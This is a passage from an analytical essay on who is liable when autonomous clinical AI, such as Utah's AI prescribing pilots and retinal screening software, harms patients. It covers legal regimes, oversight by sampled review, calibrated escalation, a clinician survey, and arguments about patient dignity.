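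Under pre-emption, a company that submits to the strictest federal review may owe injured patients the least. This is defensible if the review is good, since juries see the person who went blind and not the thousands who kept their sight. But it leaves that person to bear the harm from a decision that benefited everyone else. Doctronic, which has no FDA authorisation for its software, could not use the *Riegel* defence.

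### Has a court ruled on an autonomous system?

No court appears to have decided, on the merits, whether anyone is liable for an injury caused by an autonomous clinical system. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that the health-related AI lawsuits it reviewed were generally at an early stage and had produced no such decision. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, is more confident about liability for AI in general. He told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

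By contrast, Bettelheim reports that a software developer was not liable in a 2023 Alabama case because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A patient had died after a clinic used the software, which was not autonomous, to screen for heart abnormalities. The maker of the eye software could hardly rely on such an agreement, since it sells its product as needing no doctor to make the decision. Removing the clinician therefore weakens the claim against the doctor and deprives the developer of one of its best defences.

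Patients have sued insurers for allegedly letting algorithms refuse to pay for care without a meaningful review by a doctor, claiming that this was an unfair or deceptive business practice under state law. In early rulings, two district courts held that federal Medicare law blocked those claims, but not others such as breach of contract. Another court let similar claims proceed against a private insurer covered by a different federal statute. These cases are ongoing and concern payment rather than diagnosis, but they show that a patient's remedy for an automated decision can depend on which federal law applies.

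### The same patient in Europe

The European Union has largely settled whether software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the man's clinic were in Spain and had installed the system in 2024, the 1985 rules would probably still apply to him.

The new directive also makes a claim easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely, and the company then has to disprove it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Significant drug device developments of 2025* (2025), patients can sue the maker of a defective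 component as well as the maker of the whole product. A manufacturer may escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states can choose not to allow this defence. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person under the directive.

These presumptions would help a patient if a hidden bug had made the software misread their photographs. They help the man much less, because nobody disputes what happened to him. He has to persuade a court that software is defective even if it misses cases at exactly the rate stated on its label.

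Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Wei and colleagues doubt that missing a lesion makes an algorithm defective, since software can perform poorly without being unsafe. That distinction seems too fine for a screening test, which makes people safer only by finding disease. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that patients can expect an especially high level of safety from pacemakers, given how vulnerable they are if one fails. But patients can't reasonably expect a screening test to catch everything, and a court could reasonably find that 87% was good enough. It would be more natural to compare the algorithm with the specialist or rival software that the man might otherwise have had.

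Cost may also keep an injured patient out of court. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 member states between 2000 and 2016. They attribute the low number to the expense of litigation, which rises with technical complexity.

The patient might do better against the hospital. In many European countries, hospitals answer to patients under contract law, which typically presumes the hospital was at fault unless it proves it was careful. Patients often have longer to sue under contract law as well. In Italy, the deadline is ten years for a contract claim and five for a negligence claim. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so.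 National rules therefore govern claims that a hospital or doctor used AI carelessly, and few of those rules are specific to AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the WHO's European region had liability standards for errors by health AI.

The directive does not cover the United Kingdom, where an organisation that defends doctors against malpractice claims wants the government to classify AI as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It warned in June that doctors and the NHS could otherwise bear the full cost of errors in other people's software, such as when AI misses a lung tumour on an X-ray, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026). The body that handles negligence claims against English hospitals is preparing guidance.

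### Insurance and small print

Companies can accept more responsibility than the law imposes or try to accept less, and Doctronic has done some of both. In *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, Saag, a practising doctor, reports that the company bought malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a physician, and concludes that it is taking on the liability a doctor would usually carry. But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the Stanford analysis of the pilot, reports that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system.

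The insurance and the disclaimer are compatible, but together they offer patients less protection than the insurance alone suggests. A malpractice policy pays only when the insured company is liable, so a successful disclaimer would protect the insurer as well. American courts do not always enforce such terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a form in which a patient had given up the right to sue a hospital for negligence, partly because a sick person cannot realistically bargain over the terms. A patient in another state could not be sure of the same result, and might decide not to pursue a claim after reading the disclaimer.

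Utah's later pilot with Nolla bans such disclaimers. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* also required Nolla to submit its user terms to the state before launch, and makes it fully responsible for monitoring and maintaining the system. These terms do not make Nolla liable for every bad outcome, so a patient with a burnt face still has to prove negligence or a defect, but the company cannot use a disclaimer she accepted as a defence.

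Autonomous software is also hard to insure. The occasional mistakes of 1,000 doctors are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can predict the yearly total fairly well. But if one program serves all their patients, a bad update could injure hundreds of people in a week. An insurer would have to either charge for that possibility, with almost no past claims to guide it, or cap what it pays.

The makers of autonomous retinal screening took on liability earlier than most. The AMA's policy has for some years been that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it, including by carrying insurance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, welcomed that policy, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, said the company's work aligned with it. Accepting liability made commercial sense, since few family doctors would want to be liable for a test they cannot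 check. It is less clear what the blind man would get from it. A company can accept the doctor's liability for negligence without agreeing to pay every patient whose disease its software misses, if it misses no more cases than expected.

### Proposals to move the cost

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief on liability for clinical AI. The brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026). Under such a clause, a hospital that buys software may have to cover the vendor's legal losses. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control, as Vaidya reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026).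 The AMA also warns that patients may be unable to recover damages for defective or badly introduced systems, according to the law firm Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026).

In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harm from AI whose use they require. Protecting the blind man's doctor seems fair because she did nothing wrong, but it would not by itself make anyone else liable. If the software is not legally defective and the clinic was careful, he would have one fewer possible defendant. Broad protection could also cover a doctor who used the software as intended but ignored his blurred vision.

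Provider groups made a similar case to the FDA, arguing that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Hospitals generally also want vendors to monitor the systems, since outsiders struggle to find flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The hospitals are right that the maker knows its model best, but the maker may not know that a clinic's lens is dirty or that its staff don't call patients back. The FDA also cannot award damages, so even strict duties for makers would not directly compensate an injured patient.

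#### Bills in Congress

Senator Bill Cassidy released his draft PATIENT AI Act on the same day as the AMA's brief. The draft would do very little about liability. Mintz reports that it would convene a public meeting to discuss how to divide liability among providers, insurers, developers and others, and to propose recommendations. This may be prudent before courts have decided any cases, but it would not change the man's position. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of 2026, so someone else would have to advance the draft. Stand for Health Freedom's *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* (2026), a letter from an advocacy group, objects that the draft gives patients no explicit right to refuse autonomous care.

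Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify all AI systems, including those in health care, as products, according to Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill*. Individuals could then sue developers under federal law for defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill would settle whether software is a product, but courts would still have to decide whether a known miss rate is a defect.

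Another draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* explains that it could treat a hospital as a developer if the hospital substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. If the developer and the hospital both contributed to the harm, liability would be joint and several, so the patient could collect the full sum from either, and the two would have to settle their shares between themselves. A clinic that changed the software's cut-off to shorten its waiting list might be treated as a developer.

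#### Paying without proof of fault

A no-fault scheme would pay the man without requiring him to prove that anyone was careless or anything was defective. The United States already does this for certain vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose, and New Zealand does it for many injuries from medical treatment. Søren Holm and two colleagues argued in 2021 that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation in health care because it makes fault harder to establish.

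This approach suits errors within the software's specified error rate better than the alternatives do, because the number of misses is predictable and everyone who has the exam benefits from the system that produces them. Suppose again that 5,000 people have the exam, the software misses 130 of the 1,000 who have the disease, and one of the 130 goes blind. A payment of $1 million would cost $200 per exam, which could make cheap screening expensive. A payment of $100,000 would cost only $20 per exam, but it would fall far short of covering the costs of lifelong blindness.

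The main objection is that makers have less reason to improve their software if they pay the same levy however many cases it misses. A scheme could charge more for worse software, as insurers charge bad drivers more, but someone would have to keep counting the misses. Defining an injury is also difficult. New Zealand's scheme excludes harm that results wholly or substantially from the patient's underlying condition. Diabetes damaged the man's eyes and the software failed to detect the damage, so even a no-fault scheme might have to decide what an acceptable test would have found.

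#### Making the software a legal person

Some people have proposed that the software itself should be liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be held responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not take up the idea. Legal personhood does not require feelings or a conscience, since companies already have it, but software owns nothing. A judgment against it would be worthless unless the maker had to give it money or insurance, and the law can simply require the maker to be insured. Personhood might even help the maker by letting it leave its debts with software that cannot pay them.

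A newer and more practical American proposal is the *Clinical AI Services Act*, published by ALEC, a group that drafts conservative model laws for state legislators. The act would create a new class of health-care provider for autonomous AI. The provider would be a corporate body, so patients would have someone to sue. A similar model bill, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would define liability and insurance requirements, partly to reassure investors. Doctors have resisted the idea. *Resolution 1* (2026), a proposal submitted to the American Medical Association in March, asked it to draft laws against independent licences for AI "providers".

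ALEC's bill would also describe autonomous clinical AI as a professional service rather than a commercial device. This could hurt patients more than it helps them, because courts have traditionally refused to apply strict product liability to services. The blind man would have a licensed provider to sue, but he might have to prove that it was negligent even though it had performed exactly as its label said it would.

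## Does a clinician's signature or spot check restore accountability?

Each prescription from Nolla's acne app carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, says in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that Doctronic's renewals will also list one of the company's physicians as the prescriber, even when the software decides alone.

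The doctor's name on a prescription gives a pharmacist someone to call and an injured patient someone to sue. The doctor who signs is normally responsible for problems the prescription causes, but according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello thinks it is unclear whether the company behind the AI will have the same responsibility. Nau says Doctronic has acknowledged that both it and its physicians are liable. But in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. If a court enforced terms like these, the doctor named on the prescription might be the easiest person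 left to sue.

However, a doctor's signature does not mean the doctor can explain the decision. If a patient asks why she got this cream and not another, a doctor who signed without seeing the photographs can only look up the software's log.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people can play a similar part in automated systems. When the system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame, even if she had little control over what it did. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation.

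One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. It sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

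American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. The autopilot had worked as certified, because its certification allowed it to hand control to a human in an emergency. Elish argues that the pilots were therefore the only part of the system that could officially malfunction.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while the software controlled the car. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

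The human operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction unless a patient reported pain. The public also heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault.

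A doctor whose name is on a prescription she never saw knows as little as those technicians did. But the public may see her as more like the pilot, because a doctor's name on a prescription normally means that a doctor made the decision. Her position could be even worse if she approved the case after a 20-second glance, because that would leave a record of her agreement.

Elish writes about how Americans perceive blame, not about legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. Not everyone in a crumple zone is innocent, either. A doctor who lets thousands of prescriptions a month go out under her name, knowing she cannot check them, is responsible for agreeing to do that.

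### Reviewers who agree too easily

Even a doctor who looks at a case may miss the machine's mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

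Training may not solve the problem. In a 2026 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues gave chatbot suggestions to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI literacy course. Doctors who received sound suggestions scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%.

Agreement between a doctor and a machine can also be misleading. According to research by Rosenbacke and others, cited by Omeljančiuk and colleagues, doctors tend to stop questioning their first impression when AI confirms it. This leads to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the software are. Showing the software's reasoning did not help much.

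This is a problem for Utah's pilots because companies earn lighter supervision partly by showing that physicians agree with their software. A physician who sees the software's choice before making her own will probably agree more often, so automation bias could help a poor system qualify for less review. Doctronic's reviewers did question 9% of the renewals the software recommended. A better test would have physicians choose a treatment based on the patient's answers and photographs before seeing the software's choice.

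### What a 10% sample can catch

In the final stage of the Nolla pilot, physicians may review as few as 10% of prescriptions. If they pick these at random and always recognise a mistake, each mistake has a 90% chance of going unreviewed, and the chance that *n* mistakes all go unreviewed is 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 mistakes and 4.7% for 29, so the app must make 29 mistakes before there is at least a 95% chance that a reviewer has caught one or more.

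If the reviewer recognises only 70% of the mistakes she sees, each mistake has a 7% chance of being caught, and the number rises to 42. Doctronic's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy would allow a monthly review of only 5% to 10% of renewals, and reviewing 5% could double these numbers.

| Share of prescriptions reviewed | Mistakes needed if the reviewer spots all she sees | Mistakes needed if she spots 70% |
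|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 20% | 14 | 20 |

How long this takes depends on the error rate. If an app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets one in 100 wrong, it will make 42 mistakes in about four months. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, making 42 mistakes will take three and a half years. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to spot every mistake. If she shares one of the software's blind spots, she may never catch that kind of error, however many cases she reads.

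Random sampling is good at detecting a pattern of errors. Suppose a bad update makes the app get 10% of its prescriptions wrong. A monthly sample of 100 would contain about ten mistakes, and even the imperfect reviewer would probably notice seven of them and report the problem. She would do much less for individual patients, because she would find only about seven of every 100 people with a wrong prescription, and some of those would already have used the drug for weeks.

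A clean record can also reassure people too much. If none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 500. Among 100,000 patients, 0.6% would mean 600 people seriously harmed. Discussing Doctronic in Fortune (2026), John Whyte of the American Medical Association argued that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. The state might also not hear about the harm, because Utah relies on monthly reports from Nolla, as KSL describes, and a patient with a bad rash might delete the app without reporting it.

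### Asking for help when unsure

A random sample misses most individual mistakes, so it makes sense to send doctors the cases most likely to be wrong, before the patient gets the drug. Software can do this by estimating its confidence in each decision and escalating any case below a threshold. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's physicians will review cases the system escalates because of uncertainty, as well as the monthly sample.

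This works only if the system's confidence estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right. Of all the decisions a calibrated system rates at 90%, about 90% are correct. Suppose an app prescribes on its own whenever its confidence is at least 99%. If it is calibrated, about ten of every 1,000 prescriptions it rates at 99% will be mistakes. If it is overconfident and only 90% of those prescriptions are correct, about 100 will be mistakes, and the app will escalate none of them.

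Calibration alone is not enough. An app that gave every patient a confidence of 90% and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to escalate. An app can also be calibrated overall but badly overconfident about patients with a rare skin type.

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomous prescribing needs calibrated escalation, an explanation for the clinician of why the software is uncertain, and a traceable record of the reasoning behind each decision. They note that neural networks are often miscalibrated and that language models tend to be overconfident.

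They also argue that a system with these safeguards would lose much of its autonomy and look more like closely supervised decision support. That is right for the cases it escalates, but no clinician reviews the cases in which its confidence is high enough to proceed alone. How many cases that covers, and so how much autonomy remains, depends on where someone sets the threshold. There may be many. Doctronic's software would have renewed 72% of its early requests without a doctor.

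### A survey of 136 prescribers

LaRocco and colleagues tested their proposals in an anonymous online survey of 136 American clinicians who can prescribe drugs. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Eighty-six percent of the clinicians already used AI at work.

The survey first asked clinicians whether they would support AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for those with them. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, support was 5% or less. That includes new prescriptions for low-risk drugs, which Nolla's acne app writes.

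When asked how much calibrated escalation would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without such a mechanism. This group may include people who would oppose AI prescribing even with one, because the question had no separate option for them and the strongest answer was also true of them.

The respondents also rated how safe two systems were compared with one that never escalates, with 3 meaning equally safe. The system with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71, and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06. Respondents apparently thought unreliable escalation was worse than none, perhaps because it creates false confidence. But the survey defined escalation without explaining calibration, so some people may simply have disliked the word "uncalibrated".

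Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to be mainly responsible for setting the threshold. Most preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several interests, though no single option won a majority.

Clinicians wanted different information in an escalated case depending on why the software was uncertain. When several drugs were reasonable and the evidence did not favour one, 71% wanted a summary of the options with the software's confidence in each. When the software had data on few similar patients, only 36.9% wanted that summary, and 46.9% wanted the patient's clinical data with no recommendation. Withholding a recommendation in the second situation is a sensible guard against automation bias, because the software has little basis for one.

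#### Who is responsible for a bad reaction?

The survey then described four versions of a case in which a patient has a serious reaction to a drug that an AI newly prescribed. In two versions, the AI neither reported its confidence nor escalated the case. In the other two, it did both, and a clinician agreed with the prescription and recorded why. In each pair, the AI's confidence was low in one version and high in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

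On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four versions. The gap was least clear when the AI had low confidence and a clinician approved the prescription anyway. Patients received the lowest responsibility score every time, although respondents were told that the patients had consented to the use of AI.

That low score affects the main comparison, because averaging the clinician's score with the patient's makes "individuals" look less responsible than the clinician alone. LaRocco and colleagues note an exception to the pattern when they describe each party's scores for cases the AI escalated. So these results do not show that clinicians see themselves as less responsible than the company once they have approved a prescription.

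Two smaller differences depended on the AI's confidence. When the AI did not escalate, respondents gave AI organisations 0.29 points more responsibility if it had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. When it did escalate, they gave the clinician 0.16 points less if it had been highly confident. LaRocco and colleagues take the second result to mean that clinicians accept more responsibility when they knowingly make a judgement under uncertainty. This is plausible, but the difference is small, and the researchers did not plan the comparison as a formal test.

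Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey also did not test whether clinicians would accept responsibility if they had too little time to study the case. Many written comments were about liability, and one respondent wrote that "if providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

### When review makes care worse

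More review does not always make renewals safer. Utah's AI policy office argues in its May memorandum, much as Doctronic did in its proposal, that ordinary renewals often get little individual attention, though the office admits that national data are limited. Utah lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring a doctor to check every AI renewal could therefore hold the software to a stricter standard than some existing ways of renewing or refilling a prescription.

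Delay can be dangerous too. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths each year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes patients who cannot afford the drug.

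A reviewer can also add mistakes. Doctronic's first reviewer held up nine in every 100 recommended renewals, and a second physician would have approved about six of those nine. If the second physician was right, the review delayed six patients unnecessarily to stop three renewals that needed a closer look. Those delays may still be justified if one of the three renewals would have caused a haemorrhage, but may not be if all three were for allergy tablets.

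Review also takes doctors' time. If a physician spent five minutes on each of 10,000 renewals a month, review would take 833 hours a month, the work of about five full-time doctors. Many Utah counties are short of doctors, and some of those hours would otherwise go to patients who need an examination.

The memorandum's proposals for riskier drugs are more selective. Before each renewal of certain blood thinners, the software would have to ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, planned operations and new medicines that interact with the drug. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician and have their kidney function checked after about 90 days, and a physician would then review the treatment twice a year. This seems a better use of doctors than having them glance at every renewal, particularly since the office accepts that missing information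 matters most in long-term illness.

### What the named doctor would need

A doctor can fairly be held accountable for supervising an autonomous system only if she has enough time to do it. Reviewing 10% of 10,000 monthly prescriptions means checking 1,000 cases, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each. A company that gives her eight hours a month allows less than 30 seconds per case, and should not be able to blame her for what she misses.

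The reviewing clinician also needs the right information. For the acne app, this would include the photographs, the patient's answers, the software's confidence and what happened to the patient's skin afterwards. For renewals, some of this information may not exist. Nau points out that Doctronic's software cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. He also worries that the patient's usual doctor, who knows the patient best, may not find out about the renewal and so might have no chance to object.

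A reviewing clinician's objections must also have consequences. Doctronic's proposal lets pharmacists send any AI renewal to one of the company's physicians, which could stop a single bad prescription. A doctor who finds the same mistake in seven patients needs the power to stop the software from prescribing to anyone until the company fixes the mistake. She should not need permission from a manager whose revenue depends on keeping the software running. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board will oversee the prescription reviews in Nolla's pilot. This should make the reviews more independent, but the physician would also need the power to pause the app.

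Finally, someone has to pay the supervising clinician. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that doctors already do much of their renewal work without reimbursement. If supervision were unpaid too, she would probably do it with a quick click at the end of the day. Paying her for each case would reward speed, and paying her for each approval would be worse. A salary for protected hours would give her less reason to hurry.

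With all of this in place, a doctor could reasonably be held accountable for how well she supervised the app. She still could not give her own reasons for a prescription she had never seen, so it would be more honest to name her as the system's supervisor than as the prescriber.

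## What is patient dignity, and can a machine's decision violate it?

A doctor can conscientiously supervise an acne app without ever learning that a particular patient exists. Some people think this wrongs the patient, even if the prescribed cream works and an insurer would pay for any harm, and they usually say it offends her dignity. "Dignity" has several meanings, and a machine threatens some kinds more than others.

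### Worth that nobody can lose, and worth that others can damage

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person cannot be replaced. Everyone has dignity equally, and nobody can earn more of it or lose it. Ng's *(Re)considering Human Dignity in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Kant's view that using a person as a mere means is a "crime against the dignity that belongs to him as a human being". The word "mere" matters because doctors and patients use each other for income and treatment, which is not wrong in itself. It is wrong to use someone while ignoring that she has purposes of her own.

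On this account, illness, insults and bad decisions do not take away a patient's dignity. Others can at most fail to respect it, and only something capable of respect can do that. Software that wrongly clears a patient's X-ray therefore does not disrespect him, just as a falling roof tile does not disrespect the man it hits. However, the people who chose to rely on the software may have disrespected him.

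The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt accepts this equal worth but adds kinds of dignity that people can lose. One comes from rank or achievement and another from good character. The most important in medicine is the dignity of identity, which is roughly a person's sense of herself as whole and independent. Humiliation by other people can damage it, and so can incontinence or old age. Nora Jacobson, who interviewed people in Toronto about dignity and health, draws a similar line between human dignity, which everyone has, and social dignity, which people gain or lose through the way others treat them. Nobody has to intend the damage to dignity in Nordenfelt's sense, so a machine could easily cause it, as can a hospital gown that opens at the back.

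Catholic teaching also holds that everyone has equal worth, but derives that worth from God. In his *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025), written for a congress on AI and medicine, Pope Leo XIV welcomed the benefits of medical technology but called human relationships irreplaceable in care. He wrote that devices must never detract from the relationship between patients and the people who treat them. That standard counts against replacing a woman's family doctor with an app, but it has less force if she has no doctor, because the app would not be detracting from an existing relationship.

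Leo went further in 2026. According to Avvenire's *Il corpo e la cura che l’algoritmo non conosce* (2026), his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* describes leaving an algorithm to decide who deserves access to care as "a silent injustice". On 30 October he told AI researchers that decisions affecting human life must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* summarises the same speech more strictly, as a rule against delegating life-or-death decisions to machines. In medicine, having a doctor review a sample of cases might count as oversight, but a ban on delegation would require a person to make each life-or-death decision.

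Leo's examples do not make clear which he meant for hospitals. His warning that a person could be "reduced to a mere data point" (the English wording in Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*) was about military target lists and border databases.

### Does the word add anything?

The philosopher Ruth Macklin thinks medical ethics could do without the concept of dignity. In *Dignity is a useless concept*, Macklin (2003) argues that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of more precise ideas or mere slogans. For example, according to an essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, she thinks people who talk about dying with dignity mean that patients should make their own decisions about life-sustaining treatment. She also finds that the word "dignity" in human-rights documents means no more than respect for persons, which already requires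 consent and confidentiality.

The philosopher Linda Barclay replies that respecting a patient's autonomy is not the same as treating the patient with dignity. A doctor could explain every option to a homeless man, obtain his consent and keep his records private, while making it plain that she finds him disgusting. Barclay adds, according to BioEdge (2026), that people regularly treated as inferiors are more vulnerable to abuse. Macklin could answer that contempt is a failure of respect for persons, but then "respect for persons" means much the same as "dignity", and the disagreement is mostly about which term to use.

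Other defenders of the word disagree about how precise it needs to be. Doris Schroeder thinks that it covers four different ideas and is useful once people say which one they mean. Ng prefers to keep it broad, because no list of specific values will ever be complete and ethics needs a central idea to return to. The ethicist Charles Foster similarly sees dignity as what joins many principles. This broad view may be a good way to organise ethics, but it does not help a patient who says that an app violated her dignity. It is fair to ask her what happened, and if the app misdiagnosed her or leaked her photographs, Macklin's more precise words are enough to describe it.

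Ng imagines an AI that has replaced every doctor and has no problems with privacy, bias or autonomy. If patients would still have a complaint, dignity covers something that Macklin's list leaves out. People have offered at least four accounts of what that complaint could be, and it helps to try each of them on the same few cases:

- A laboratory analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample and releases a normal result that no person has looked at.
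- A man opens an app and reads that he has pancreatic cancer and probably less than a year to live.
- A hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it. Software gives it to the patient with the lower SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each.
- A human doctor gives a heavy drinker four minutes, looks at her screen throughout and remarks that he brought his liver disease on himself.

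### The patient as data

People subject to decisions by algorithms dislike "being reduced to a percentage", as Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, note from earlier research. Horvath and Lorincz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care*, define dehumanisation in similar terms, as a process, often unintended, that reduces people to objects, categories or data. The argument behind the complaint has three premises:

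1. Nobody may treat a person as an interchangeable object.
2. An autonomous system deals only with the data it has about a patient, and treats any two patients with the same data alike.
3. Deciding about someone in that way treats her as an interchangeable object.

The potassium test shows that the last premise is too broad. The analyser deals only with a tube of blood and gives the same result for any two tubes with the same potassium level. Nobody objects, because the tube contains everything relevant to measuring potassium. Treating someone as data wrongs them only when the decision depends on something the data leave out.

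That could happen with the ventilator. But a score that leaves out who the patients are is also one way of respecting their equal worth, because it leaves out that one is homeless and the other paid for the hospital's new wing. The result will still be unfair if the data are. Avvenire describes algorithms that used past spending to estimate how much care people needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithms rated them healthier than white patients who were equally ill. Macklin would call this discrimination, and that word seems better here because it is more precise.

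Human doctors also sort people into categories. According to Horvath and Lorincz, clinicians under constant stress may distance themselves from patients for self-protection, and this can improve their clinical performance. The doctor who sees a patient as just another drinker may know less about him than a good questionnaire would have collected. If the man with pancreatic cancer had asked a human specialist how long he had left, her estimate would also have been based on what happened to other people like him. It is wrong to decide about someone without the facts that matter, but doctors do this too.

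### Nobody to recognise the patient

Ng accepts that human worth is inherent but argues that it becomes real only in relationships. Ng assumes that someone has to acknowledge a patient's worth in words or actions, that only a person can do this, and that a patient treated by an AI has no such person. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who saw another person's suffering as a call that demands a response. They argue that software can process the signs of pain but cannot receive them as a call, so the patient has nobody to entrust with her vulnerability.

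An obvious objection is that family and friends can acknowledge her. Ng replies that people most need acknowledgement when they are ill, because illness brings nakedness, incontinence and dependence on others. That is a good reason to have caring people in hospitals, but a weaker one for having people make every decision there. A nurse who washes a patient without embarrassment probably does more for his sense of worth than the radiologist who reads his scan in another building. For decades, patients have accepted radiologists and pathologists they never meet. If dignity required whoever makes a decision to acknowledge the patient, much ordinary medicine would violate it.

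The blood test raises no problem, since a considerate person can take the sample. The family of the patient who loses the ventilator will need someone to sit with them whether a person or a machine made the decision. The argument is strongest for the man who reads that he is dying, with nobody there to see how he takes it. But he lacks company, which a doctor could provide while relying on the same software. A human presence is also not enough by itself, since the drinker had someone with him and might have preferred to be alone.

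### Nobody to give reasons or hear them

On a broadly Kantian view, respecting someone as a rational being includes discussing with her what others propose to do to her. This suggests another argument:

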